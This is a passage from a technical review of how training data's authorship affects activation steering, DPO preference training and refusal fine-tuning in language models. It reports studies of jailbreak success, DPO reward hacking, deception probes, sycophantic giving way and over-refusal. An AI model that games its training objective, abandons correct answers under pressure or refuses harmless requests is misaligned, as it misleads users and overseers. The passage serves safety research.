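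In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to this calculation, with topic in place of authorship. They built steering vectors for ten concepts, once from examples with the natural mix of topics and once from a set in which about 90% came from one cluster of topics. Their version of the difference of means subtracts the average over all concepts instead of the average over a set of negatives. With the skewed data, the vectors had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and their steering score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction from the vectors brought the score back up to 0.583. If the vectors consisted only of a concept component and a topic component at right angles to each other, a cosine of 0.849 would mean that the topic component was about 1.6 times as large as the concept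 component.

Deleting an unwanted direction works this well only when that direction is separate from the concept. Fomin found that the directions that identify a dataset partly overlap with those that matter for safety, and that projecting out the dataset directions didn't close the gap between the two kinds of test. Where the two overlap, the simple cosine formula doesn't hold, and removing the source's style also removes some of the concept.

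### When equal shares fail to cancel

The calculation assumes that a source model writes in the same style whatever the label. If its style shifts the activations by $s_+$ in positive examples and $s_-$ in negative ones, the source term becomes $p\,s_+-q\,s_-$. If one model writes every example, then $p=q=1$, and with $s_+=3$ and $s_-=1$ the source term is 2. The cosine is then 0.45, much worse than for the 60/40 mixture above.

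Refusals are a likely case, because a model may refuse in a style that it uses for nothing else. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and classified the replies. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, and 72% of those 144 bare refusals read "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." A vector that contrasts GPT-4o's refusals with its ordinary answers would contain brevity and apology as well as refusal, even though GPT-4o wrote both.

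Newer models vary their wording more, but they also have distinctive styles. Claude Opus 4.6 apologised in about 1% of its refusals and expressed moral disapproval of the request in 82%. Across the OpenAI and Anthropic models that Li and colleagues compared, the share of refusals containing an apology fell from more than 90% in early 2024 to between 0% and 4% in early 2026. The style of borrowed refusals therefore depends on the source model and its age.

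Incidental features of the examples can affect the target model's behaviour. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) steered a model along several refusal directions, each built from a different part of the data. All of them reliably produced refusals, but the main type of refusal changed with the direction. In a fine-tuning experiment, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) replaced a standard refusal sentence with 15 hand-written alternatives and left the explanation after it unchanged. The trained models then complied with more harmless requests that look harmful. They complied with even more when the training data contained only the explanation. Repeated wording therefore caused some of the unnecessary refusals, but varying it did not eliminate them.

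A label can also coincide with a feature of the output unrelated to style. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examined vectors built from a model's own successes and failures at recognising contradictions. Nearly every success ended in the word "contradiction" and nearly every failure in "entailment", so the difference captured a preference for one answer word over the other. Extracting the vector with principal component analysis instead didn't avoid the problem.

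Equal shares also fail when the source model has to act out a trait. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a Qwen 2.5 model told to "act paranoid" gave a shallow performance, with reminders that it was only an AI and advice to seek professional help. A version trained on paranoid responses described specific slights and rumours, with no disclaimers. *CoMPosT* (2023), a study of simulated personas, calls a portrayal a caricature if it exaggerates the features that make its subject recognisable. Positive examples written on instruction may contain this kind of caricature, while the negative examples are in the model's normal voice.

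Even within a single model, instructed deception can differ from spontaneous deception. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, had Llama 3.1 70B deceive users in some scenarios because it was told to, and in others because the situation gave it a reason. The directions for the two kinds of deception had a cosine of 0.52 for made-up facts and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated directions, so they had a good deal in common but were far from identical. Probes trained on instructed deception reached 89.3% accuracy on spontaneous deception, against 93.4% for probes trained on spontaneous examples, which suggests that acted examples are imperfect but not useless. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the more basic concern that a model playing a deceptive character may not intend to deceive anyone, in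 which case the positive examples lack the property the detector is meant to detect.

### A source-only baseline

For behaviour-control data, the counterpart of the half-input test is the source-only baseline, which predicts labels from signs of authorship alone. If the dataset records who wrote each example, the baseline predicts the label that is more common for that author. If it doesn't, one can train a classifier to recognise the authors from text they wrote for unrelated prompts, apply it to the control data, and predict the labels from its guesses. The prompts should be unrelated because a classifier trained on the control data could learn to detect the concept instead of the author.

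When there are equally many positive and negative examples, and the authors are known, the baseline's accuracy is

$$\frac{1+|p-q|}{2}$$

It therefore measures exactly the imbalance that enters the source term, but not $s$, so a score close to chance can still matter. A 60/40 split gives a baseline accuracy of only 60%, but with $s=3$ the source term is more than half the size of the concept term. Under the same assumptions, Huang and Goyal's mixture of Gemma and Mistral answers, which has a baseline of about 70%, would have a cosine of 0.64.

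A high score proves that a shortcut exists, but not that a trained model uses it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes this distinction for half-input tests in general. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) describes how Srikanth and Rudinger altered inputs in natural language inference to check whether models relied on the hypothesis alone. The models still used the premise, as Proebsting and Poliak acknowledge in discussing the limits of their own results. The equivalent check here is to rewrite an answer in the other author's style, keep its substance, and see whether the prediction changes. There is less doubt with a difference of means, because the calculation can't leave out a cue. If the source's style shifts the target's activations and the shares are unequal, the vector includes the source term.

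A low score from a classifier that sees only part of the input does not rule out a shortcut. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built a version of SNLI with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. The label could always be read from the two words together but not from either alone, so classifiers that saw only the premise or only the hypothesis failed to detect the shortcut. The real SNLI contained a milder case. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 70.1%, and adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6% and solved 15% of the examples that had counted as hard.

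Control data could hide a shortcut in the same way. Suppose two models each write half of the refusals and half of the ordinary answers, and one refuses briefly and answers at length while the other does the opposite. The source-only and length-only baselines would both score 50%. A probe that combined source and length could label every example correctly without representing refusal.

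## Preference pairs that mix two authors

One of the easiest ways to build a preference pair is to label each answer by which model wrote it. A developer marks a strong model's answer as preferred and the target model's own attempt as rejected, without comparing the two.

In *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues tested how mixing two authors in preference pairs affects safety. They built seven preference datasets from the same 10,000 prompts and used DPO to train six target models on each.

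### Seven datasets from the same prompts

The six target models, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, had 7 or 8 billion parameters. All six first went through supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, half of them from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. The prompts for the preference pairs also came from SafeRLHF.

In three of the datasets, an answer's author determined whether it was labelled preferred or rejected. The rejected answer was always the target model's own, and the preferred answer came from GPT-4o, a larger open model, or SafeRLHF. Wang and colleagues call the SafeRLHF answers "human-chosen", which is easy to misread as "human-written". People chose them from answers that Alpaca models wrote.

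In two other datasets, a reward model picked the best and worst answers to each prompt from a pool. One pool held answers by the six targets, and the other also included answers by GPT-4o and four larger open models. Another dataset kept SafeRLHF's original pairs and their human labels. In the last dataset, the target wrote several answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best and worst of them.

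The test used 100 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

| Preferred answer / rejected answer | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mean of all six targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen / target's own | 64% | 68% | 57% |
| GPT-4o / target's own | 56% | 66% | 54% |
| Larger open model / target's own | 50% | 68% | 55% |
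| Best / worst from the six targets | 26% | 40% | 28% |
| Best / worst from all eleven models | 30% | 39% | 22% |
| Original SafeRLHF pairs, labelled by people | 27% | 41% | 26% |
| Best / worst of the target's own answers | 16% | 29% | 14% |

For all six targets, the three datasets that always rejected the target's own answer gave the highest attack success rates, and the target's own ranked answers gave the lowest. Wang and colleagues report consistent results with 10,000 prompts from another safety dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF.

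General ability barely changed. Wang and colleagues trained separate versions of the targets on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the average score over five tests of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness varied by no more than two points for any target. Some individual scores changed more. One Mistral model scored 37% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, after training on GPT-4o's answers, compared with 47% after training on the original pairs, but it gained 11 points on a test of truthfulness. Wang and colleagues conclude that the damage is specific to safety. That is a strong conclusion to draw from these tests, which mostly measure what a model learned long before preference training.

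### Why the loss falls so fast

When GPT-4o wrote the preferred answers, the training loss dropped to nearly zero within a few steps. When the pairs were made from the target model's own ranked answers, the loss fell slowly and stayed fairly high. Wang and colleagues interpret the fast drop as reward hacking, in which a model satisfies its training objective without learning what it was meant to teach.

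The target has to change only slightly for this to happen, as the DPO formula shows. With $\beta=0.1$, the value used here, a loss of 0.01 requires a difference of about 46 between the two answers' values of $\Delta$. Because $\Delta$ adds up over every token, two 200-token answers reach that difference if each token of the preferred answer becomes about 12% more likely and each token of the rejected one about 11% less likely. A general drift towards GPT-4o's manner could do this without affecting the decision to refuse.

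The drift also uses up the training signal. A pair's influence on the weights is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)])$, which is 0.5 at the start and 0.01 once the loss has fallen to 0.01. By then the pair barely changes the weights, so the model can learn little more from it about why one answer is safer than the other.

Wang and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to separate preferred from rejected answers. It separated GPT-4o's answers from the target's almost perfectly, but when both sides were the target's own ranked answers, their scores overlapped. They also plotted the classifier's loss against the attack success rate for all the targets and datasets. Attacks succeeded most often when the two sides were very easy to separate and least often when they were moderately easy to separate. The success rate rose again when the classifier could hardly tell the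 sides apart, perhaps because those pairs differed too little in safety or had contradictory labels.

A dataset that paired clear refusals with clear harmful instructions would also be very easy to separate, because the two sides differ in the intended behaviour. The classifier's score doesn't show which difference it relied on, so it would be a mistake to aim for moderate separability.

### Repairs that did not help

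If a simple cue caused the failure, removing that cue should help. Wang and colleagues tried this three times on the human-chosen pairs, starting from an attack success rate of 51%.

Length was an obvious possible explanation, because the targets' answers to the safety prompts were much longer than the SafeRLHF ones. Matching the average lengths brought the rate to 49%. Removing stray formatting, such as speaker labels, list symbols and "no input" markers, brought it to 60%. Finally, keeping only pairs whose answers GPT-4 rated equally relevant to their prompts gave 53%. With 100 test prompts, none of these results is clearly different from 51%.

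The failures don't show that style is harmless. Sun and colleagues found that a classifier can still recognise an author after such cleaning, so each repair probably left plenty of other clues. Matching average lengths also leaves differences in how the lengths are spread. But the failures don't confirm the shortcut explanation, since nobody has found the cue that the targets supposedly used. None of the repairs changed who wrote which side of the pair or included a check of which answer was safer.

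### Foreign text or mixed authorship

Wang and colleagues attribute the ranking mainly to distance from the target model. They think a model learns safety best from its own outputs, and that including other models' text makes the training less effective. One comparison in their results suggests a different explanation.

The human-chosen pairs and the original SafeRLHF pairs have the same source of preferred answers, but an Alpaca model wrote the rejected answers in the original pairs and the target wrote them in the human-chosen ones. Using the target's own rejected answers raised the attack success rate from 27% to 64% for Llama 3.1, and from 26% to 57% on average. The rate should have fallen if the main problem were training on another model's text. Wang and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but the comparison suggests that having different authors for the preferred and rejected answers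 does more harm than using another model's text.

The results from the pools fit this interpretation. The pools did about as well as the original pairs, even though most of their text came from models other than the target and the larger pool included text from GPT-4o. The human-chosen pairs also failed as badly as GPT-4o's, so the problem isn't limited to GPT-4o or to strong models.

Another possible explanation doesn't involve a stylistic shortcut. In the three worst datasets, nobody compared the two answers in each pair. The target had already been through safety training, so some of its own answers were probably good refusals, yet these pairs marked them as rejected. When a person had picked the chosen answer, they had compared it only with another Alpaca answer, and both could have been harmful. In the other four datasets, a person or a reward model had judged the answers that were paired.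 Wang and colleagues describe a variant in which the reward model chooses between GPT-4o's answer and the target's. This could help distinguish between the two explanations, but their full table of safety results doesn't include it.

The reward model also complicates the case for self-generated data. People labelled the original SafeRLHF pairs, while a reward model labelled the target's own answers, so the gap between 27% and 16% for Llama 3.1 could come from better labels as easily as from familiar text. The reward model may also have its own biases.

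The test used only 100 prompts, so a rate near 50% is uncertain by about 10 points either way. The gap between the mixed pairs and everything else is too large and consistent to be noise, but the smaller gaps are convincing only because they point the same way for all six targets. The results also lack a figure for the targets before preference training, so it is unclear whether the mixed pairs made them worse or merely failed to improve them. Because all the test requests were harmful, a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly.

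A second measure in the same experiment weakens the claim that a model's own answers are best. It counts an attack as successful if the reply contains no standard refusal phrase. On this measure, the pool of all eleven models did better than self-generated pairs for five targets and tied for the sixth. For one Mistral model, the attack success rate was 12% with the pool and 68% with self-generated pairs, although the rates were close, at 5% and 3%, when GPT-4o judged the replies. The difference between the two measures is probably due to wording. In Wang and colleagues' example replies, the model trained on the pool begins its refusal with "Sorry, but I can't", while the model trained on its own answers calls the request inappropriate for the platform. Refusals learned from other models can therefore look safer on a keyword test because they contain the phrases it checks for.

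### When fixed authors work

Labelling answers by which model wrote them can also work very well. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, that had previously had only supervised fine-tuning. For each of 271,000 prompts, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the rejected one, so neither answer came from the model being trained. They used no judge to compare the answers, and always preferred the 3B model's.

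The target's average over 11 tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Tülu 3's own preference data raised it to 63.0, but that data used answers by much larger models, which GPT-4o scored at a cost of about $10,000. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged only 57.5, about the same as the target before training. Supervised fine-tuning on Qwen answers helped only when the model that wrote them was stronger than the target. Geng and colleagues conclude that a model can learn through preference training from the difference, or delta, between two weak answers, even when neither is worth imitating.

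Size was a good guide to quality here. When GPT-4o judged the same pairs, it agreed with 80.5% of the labels, and training on its labels instead gave an average of 62.9. But when Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, a wider gap in quality improved performance only up to a point. Training the target to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers over those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse. They suspect that the rejected answers included good ones, and that training made the target less likely to produce them.

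A smaller experiment shows that the same process can amplify a purely stylistic difference. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote about 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After Geng and colleagues trained it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Fine-tuning on the three-heading answers alone lowered the number to 4.4. When both answers in a pair had three headings, the number barely changed.

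Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, give a reason for this. Suppose model $C$ writes every preferred answer and model $R$ writes every rejected one. The reward that best explains the labels is then $\ln(p_C(y\mid x)/p_R(y\mid x))$, which measures how much more likely $C$ was than $R$ to write the answer. Setting DPO's implicit reward equal to this quantity gives the model that training would reach if it ran all the way to the optimum:

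$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.1$ the exponent is 10, so the formula multiplies an answer's weight by 1,024 if $C$ is twice as likely as $R$ to write it. Real training stops long before this point, but it moves the target in the same direction, towards whatever $C$ does more than $R$, and the target can overshoot $C$. The target may become more accurate if $C$ is more accurate than $R$, but it may also use more headings if $C$ does.

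By this formula, Wang and colleagues' targets should eventually have picked up GPT-4o's refusals along with its style. They didn't, perhaps because the loss collapsed early. Stylistic differences appear throughout an answer, while the choice to refuse may depend on only a few tokens, so the targets could have satisfied the objective by learning the style before they learned to refuse.

### What delta learning did to safety

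Geng and colleagues measured safety with three tests of whether a model refuses unsafe requests and three of whether it resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Preference data for Tülu 3 8B | 11 general tests | Refusing unsafe requests | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.1 |
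| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 96.1 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 96.3 | 74.7 |
| Tülu 3's own preference data | 63.0 | 95.6 | 79.1 |

Refusal of plain harmful requests hardly changed, so pairs with fixed authors don't always destroy it. Resistance to jailbreaks fell in every case, and it fell most with the pair that did best on general tests, so choosing by those tests alone would have meant picking the least robust model in the table.

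Geng and colleagues point out that Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, scoring 57.6 against 71.1. Preferring the larger model's answers may therefore have taught the target to be less safe. This fits the formula but can't fully explain the results, because Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B, at 80.5 against 74.4, and the target still lost eight points after learning to prefer Llama 3B's answers. The drop with Tülu 3's own data led Geng and colleagues to suspect the prompts, which all of these datasets shared.

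Several differences could explain why refusals survived here and not in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The prompts were mostly general, the starting model already refused nearly everything it should, and both authors came from the same model family. The rejected responses also included none of the target's own text, so training did not directly make its existing refusals less likely. Geng and colleagues tested one arrangement that did use the target's own text, training Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers over those of a smaller Llama model. Its general average rose slightly, from 63.9 to 64.3, and fell to 63.2 when they swapped the labels. They give no safety results for that arrangement.

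### Olmo 3 and the habit of giving way

The Allen Institute for AI soon used delta learning to build Olmo 3, a family of models released with their training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the preference pairs for the reasoning models as high-contrast data, and reports that reinforcement learning produced larger gains after preference training than directly after supervised fine-tuning.

Blank and colleagues examined the 7-billion-parameter instruction model, whose preference data had two main parts of 125,000 pairs each. In the first, Qwen3-32B wrote all the preferred answers and Qwen3-0.6B wrote all the rejected ones. In the second, GPT-4.1 chose between answers from a pool of 23 open models. A further 10,000 pairs contained longer conversations.

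The experiment measured sycophantic agreement, which is when a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. The model answered a multiple-choice question, and the user replied with something like "Are you sure?" or a claim that an expert disagreed. The experiment used 11 different objections and 1,000 questions that the model had initially answered correctly. The model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards.

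The fixed-author half of the data caused most of the increase. Training on it alone produced a rate of 35%, while training on the judged half alone produced less than half of the full dataset's increase. When Blank and colleagues kept the same prompts and answers but swapped the labels, so that the small Qwen model's answers became the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

The pairs contained almost no examples of the behaviour. Only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving way. The preferred answers even agreed with users slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). But Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as likely as Qwen3-0.6B to give way in the same test. Blank and colleagues trained 15 more models on answers from different pairs of authors, and the logarithm of the ratio between the two authors' rates of giving way explained 76% of the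 variation in the results. This is good evidence that a target can inherit a difference between its sources that the developer never looked for.

Pooling seems to partly protect against this. Tülu 3's original preference data, in which GPT-4o judged answers from a pool, slightly lowered the rate of sycophantic agreement. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with answers from the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled. Supervised fine-tuning on Olmo 3's preferred answers had a much weaker effect than preference training, which suggests that the contrast between the paired answers matters more than the preferred text. Blank and colleagues didn't test compliance with harmful requests, so their results concern honesty under pressure rather than refusal.

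### More authors, with or without a judge

Geng and colleagues' success on general tests doesn't always carry over to other models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) used fixed pairs of models from the Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families to rewrite an existing preference dataset, which originally had answers from many models and labels from a judge. Training a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on the original data raised its average score on four tests by 4.8 points, while training it on the fixed-pair versions lowered that score by an average of 0.1 points. Six other models also did worse when trained on data from a fixed pair than on the original data.

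This contradicts Wang and colleagues' finding that the source of the pairs hardly matters outside safety. It also fits poorly with Geng and colleagues' result on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, where a fixed Qwen pair matched the original judged data (55.0 against 54.8). The experiments differ in their targets, source models and training settings, and it isn't clear which of these explains the different results.

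The results showed familiar signs of a shortcut. With fixed authors, the targets ranked about 27% more of the training pairs correctly but didn't do better on the tests. The larger Qwen and Gemma models wrote the longer answer more than 80% of the time. Targets trained on the OLMo pairs also did badly, even though those pairs had no such length gap. For one of those pairs, Curci and colleagues trained a classifier on only the formatting features, such as bold type and heading marks, of answers to school mathematics problems. It ranked the preferred answer above the rejected one 83% of the time, and for another pair it did so every time.

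They also identify a more realistic version of the hidden shortcut that Feng and colleagues built with code words. If one author uses headings mostly in mathematics answers and the other mostly in conversations, headings can seem unrelated to the label across the whole dataset yet predict it well within each subject, and the target can easily tell the subjects apart.

To test whether variety helps by itself, Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models without using a judge. They sorted the models into three tiers by their scores on standard tests and preferred the answer from the higher tier. The average gain grew from 0.55 to 1.45 points for one Qwen target and from 0.82 to 2.00 for a Gemma target. A second Qwen model gained a little and a Mistral model did not. All four remained well below the results with judged data, so adding authors only partly substitutes for a judge. None of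 these tests measured refusals or jailbreaks.

### The target's own answers against another model's

The studies so far mostly vary who wrote each side of a pair. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, better isolates the effect of using another model's text, because one outside model supplied the data. It trained EuroLLM-9B on data from the smaller model aya-3B. The gains were at most 1.7 points and often zero or slightly negative. With its own answers, EuroLLM came out ahead in 10 of 14 settings. The weakness of the source doesn't seem to explain this, because aya-3B came out ahead in 11 of 14 settings when it learned from its own answers. So training on another model's text probably works less well even when both sides of a pair have the same author, at least on multilingual tasks. These comparisons didn't measure safety.

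One theoretical explanation is that a fixed dataset stops matching the model as training changes the model. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses methods that avoid this by collecting new answers after each update. The targets wrote Wang and colleagues' self-generated pairs before preference training began, so continual refreshing can't be why those pairs worked.

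Some developers have nevertheless moved towards using the target model's own refusals. For the preferred answers in its safety preference data, *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared refusals written by people with refusals that the model wrote when instructed to refuse. The developers chose the model's refusals. That choice agrees with Wang and colleagues' ranking, although a developer's choice of recipe is weaker evidence than a measured attack success rate.

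Even so, training on the target's own text doesn't guarantee a safer model. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three failed attempts to use DPO to stop a small Brazilian-Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. One used pairs from an existing collection of harmful material, and another used the model's own answers. The developers blame a small dataset and the model's strong tendency to comply, and they warn that DPO can look perfect in training without changing the answers the model gives. The loss can therefore be close to zero even when training on on-policy data has failed, and only testing the trained model's free-form answers will reveal the failure.

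## Refusal examples and the line they teach

Developers usually teach refusal by supervised fine-tuning, which uses no rejected answers, so it lacks the contrast between two authors that did so much damage in preference pairs. Refusals written by another model can still cause two problems. Training on them may pull the target's writing so far towards the source model's that the target gets worse at unrelated tasks, such as mathematics. The target may also learn to draw the line between refusing and answering where the source model does, and so refuse the wrong requests. Researchers have measured the first problem far more often than the second.

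### Why a model's own refusals are the closest target

Lee and colleagues, whose THINKSAFE method trains models on their own refusals, give a theoretical reason to expect that these cost less. Their argument uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If $p$ is the original model's distribution over responses to a prompt, and $r$ is the distribution that training aims for, then

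$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)=\sum_y r(y)\log\frac{r(y)}{p(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two are identical, and large when $r$ favours responses that the original model would rarely give.

Now suppose that a guard model labels every possible response as safe or unsafe, and that $r$ may contain only safe ones. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the original model's response passes the guard. Let $p^+$ be the original distribution after one discards the failures and rescales the rest to add up to 1. For every safe response $p(y)=\alpha\,p^+(y)$, and substituting this into the definition gives

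$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)=-\log\alpha+\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^+)$$

The first term is the same for every safe target. The second is zero only if $r=p^+$, so the model's own filtered answers are the closest safe target. A teacher with any other distribution makes the second term positive.

Suppose a model complies with a dangerous request 80% of the time, refuses briefly 15% of the time and refuses with an explanation 5% of the time. Its refusals are then 75% brief and 25% explained. If it always refused, in those same proportions, its divergence from the original model would be 1.61. A teacher that also always refuses, but explains itself 75% of the time, has a divergence of 2.16. The teacher is no safer, and the extra 0.55 comes entirely from its preference for explanations.

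The theorem covers THINKSAFE itself only in part, because its instruction to refuse changes the mix of refusals on harmful prompts and so adds an excess of its own. If $\lambda$ is the share of harmful prompts, $G_b$ and $G_h$ are the teacher's average excess on harmless and harmful prompts, and $H$ is the excess from the instruction, the teacher's divergence minus THINKSAFE's is

$$(1-\lambda)\,G_b+\lambda\,G_h-\lambda H$$

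Self-generated data is closer whenever this is positive. The formula doesn't include the teacher's size, so a teacher of the same size can be as distant as a large one. Lee and colleagues didn't measure these terms directly, but they measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens under the model at each step. Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, had a perplexity of 1.55 on its own safety data and 7.35 on STAR-1, a dataset written by DeepSeek-R1.

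Training responses that are close to the model's own distribution can still fail to make it safer. Lee and colleagues tried leaving out the instruction to refuse and applying *SafeChain*'s rule, which keeps a prompt only if five sampled responses all pass the guard. The training response for each kept prompt comes from exactly the distribution that is best according to the theorem. But a prompt that the model answers safely with probability $\alpha$ is kept with probability $\alpha^5$, which is 77% when $\alpha$ is 95% and only 8% when $\alpha$ is 60%, so the kept prompts are mostly ones that the model already handles well. On Qwen3-8B, a combined score that averages three rates of harmful answers with the over-refusal rate rose from 19.6% before training to 21.3% with this method, while THINKSAFE lowered it to 4.5%.

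### What outside data costs in reasoning

Lee and colleagues compared THINKSAFE with several datasets from other sources. STAR-1 and DirectRefusal have 1,000 examples each. Each DirectRefusal example has the same fixed line in place of reasoning, followed by an existing refusal. Lee and colleagues also used 40,000 examples from *SafeChain*. They attribute its responses to the full DeepSeek-R1, although Jiang and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter distilled model. In the results for Qwen3-1.7B below, the figure for harmful answers is averaged over three tests, and the figure for reasoning over four tests of mathematics and science. Over-refusal is the share of refusals on the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, many of which contain alarming words.

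| Training data | Author of the responses | Harmful answers | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.6% | 1.2% | 64.87 |
| SafeChain | Larger DeepSeek model | 49.6% | 1.6% | 60.93 |
| STAR-1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 30.6% | 10.8% | 65.02 |
| DirectRefusal | Fixed line and existing refusals | 26.7% | 61.6% | 63.98 |
| THINKSAFE | The target itself | 22.5% | 2.0% | 64.39 |

Training on SafeChain lowered the model's reasoning score by about four points, and training on the model's own data lowered it by half a point. STAR-1 didn't lower it, so text by an outside model doesn't have to damage reasoning. The amount of training may matter as much as which model wrote the data, because the SafeChain run used 24 times as many examples as the STAR-1 run, counting repeats. On Qwen3-8B, all three datasets improved reasoning, from 76.08 to 78.68 with SafeChain, 78.59 with STAR-1 and 78.42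 with the model's own data.

A better test of authorship keeps the recipe the same and swaps which model writes the refusals. Qwen3-1.7B and a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model each wrote refusals under THINKSAFE's instruction, and each then trained on the other's. Qwen's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points. That would put it at about 42, well below the DeepSeek model's own 53.8, so Qwen didn't just drop to its teacher's level.

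In the other direction, the DeepSeek model's combined safety score rose by 14.3 points when it was trained on Qwen's refusals, compared with 8.0 points when it was trained on its own. In a larger pair, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gained 25.3 points from Qwen3-8B's data and 14.3 from its own. However, the DeepSeek models also lost reasoning ability when trained on Qwen's data. A model that refuses badly has little to learn from its own refusals, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on the target model's earlier safety training.

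The form of the training data matters even when the target model wrote all of it. Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from refusals Qwen3-4B had written, but left it in the answers to harmless prompts. After training on this version, the model scored 57.8 on reasoning, compared with 77.2 when the refusals kept their reasoning. They suspect that switching between thinking and not thinking disrupts learned patterns that the model uses for mathematics.

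### Rewriting borrowed refusals

If unfamiliar wording is the problem, the target model could rewrite the borrowed text in its own words before training on it. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tried this with s1.1-7B, an open reasoning model. They asked it to rephrase each piece of reasoning and each answer, and used the original when a rewrite was too long or mentioned the rewriting task.

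They tested three datasets, DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. R1-ACT has 859 harmful prompts, each with GPT-4o's assessment of the harm, a fixed closing sentence and an empty final answer. It also has 100 harmless prompts with answers by a distilled DeepSeek model. Higher numbers are better throughout the table.

| Dataset | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten | Safe answers, original text | Safe answers, rewritten |
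|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – | 38.3% | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that the distance between the data and the target is a main cause of the lost reasoning. In a further test with 600 examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4% as they increased the share of rewritten examples from 0% to 100%.

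Rewriting changes content and structure as well as voice. In the examples, a refusal to help sell cannabis gains suggestions about selling e-books and online courses, and a rambling STAR-1 monologue becomes a short summary with a labelled decision and response plan. Much of the damage probably came from repeating one sentence hundreds of times. Reasoning recovered by 30.2 and 21.2 points on the two datasets that repeat a fixed sentence, but by only 3.4 points on STAR-1, which is free-form prose by another model. If the main problem were that another model wrote the data, STAR-1 should have gained a lot too.

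Training on STAR-1 lowered s1.1-7B's score by 17 points in Xie and colleagues' tests but did not lower Qwen3-1.7B's in Lee and colleagues' tests. Xie and colleagues updated all the weights, whereas Lee and colleagues trained a small set of added ones, a method called LoRA that tends to preserve existing abilities. Xie and colleagues also cut responses off at 5,000 tokens instead of 32,768, so a change in response length could affect their scores more. When they tried a version of LoRA, the original DirectRefusal data barely changed reasoning or safety, while the rewritten data raised safe answers to 98.7% and left reasoning at 59.2%. This is the strongest result in favour of rewriting because it suggests that a model can learn from familiar text with much smaller changes to its weights.

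Safety data can also help a model keep refusing harmful requests while it learns something else. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) fine-tuned four models on tasks such as mathematics and medical questions, replacing a tenth of the training data with safety examples. Llama 3 gave harmful answers 6.28% of the time without safety examples, 3.62% with examples from Aegis, a public dataset, and 0.58% with examples it had generated itself. Another public dataset, BeaverTails, raised the rate to 31.60%. For Mistral, the rate was slightly lower with Aegis (12.81%) than with the model's own examples (13.68%). Accuracy on the new tasks usually changed by less than a point.

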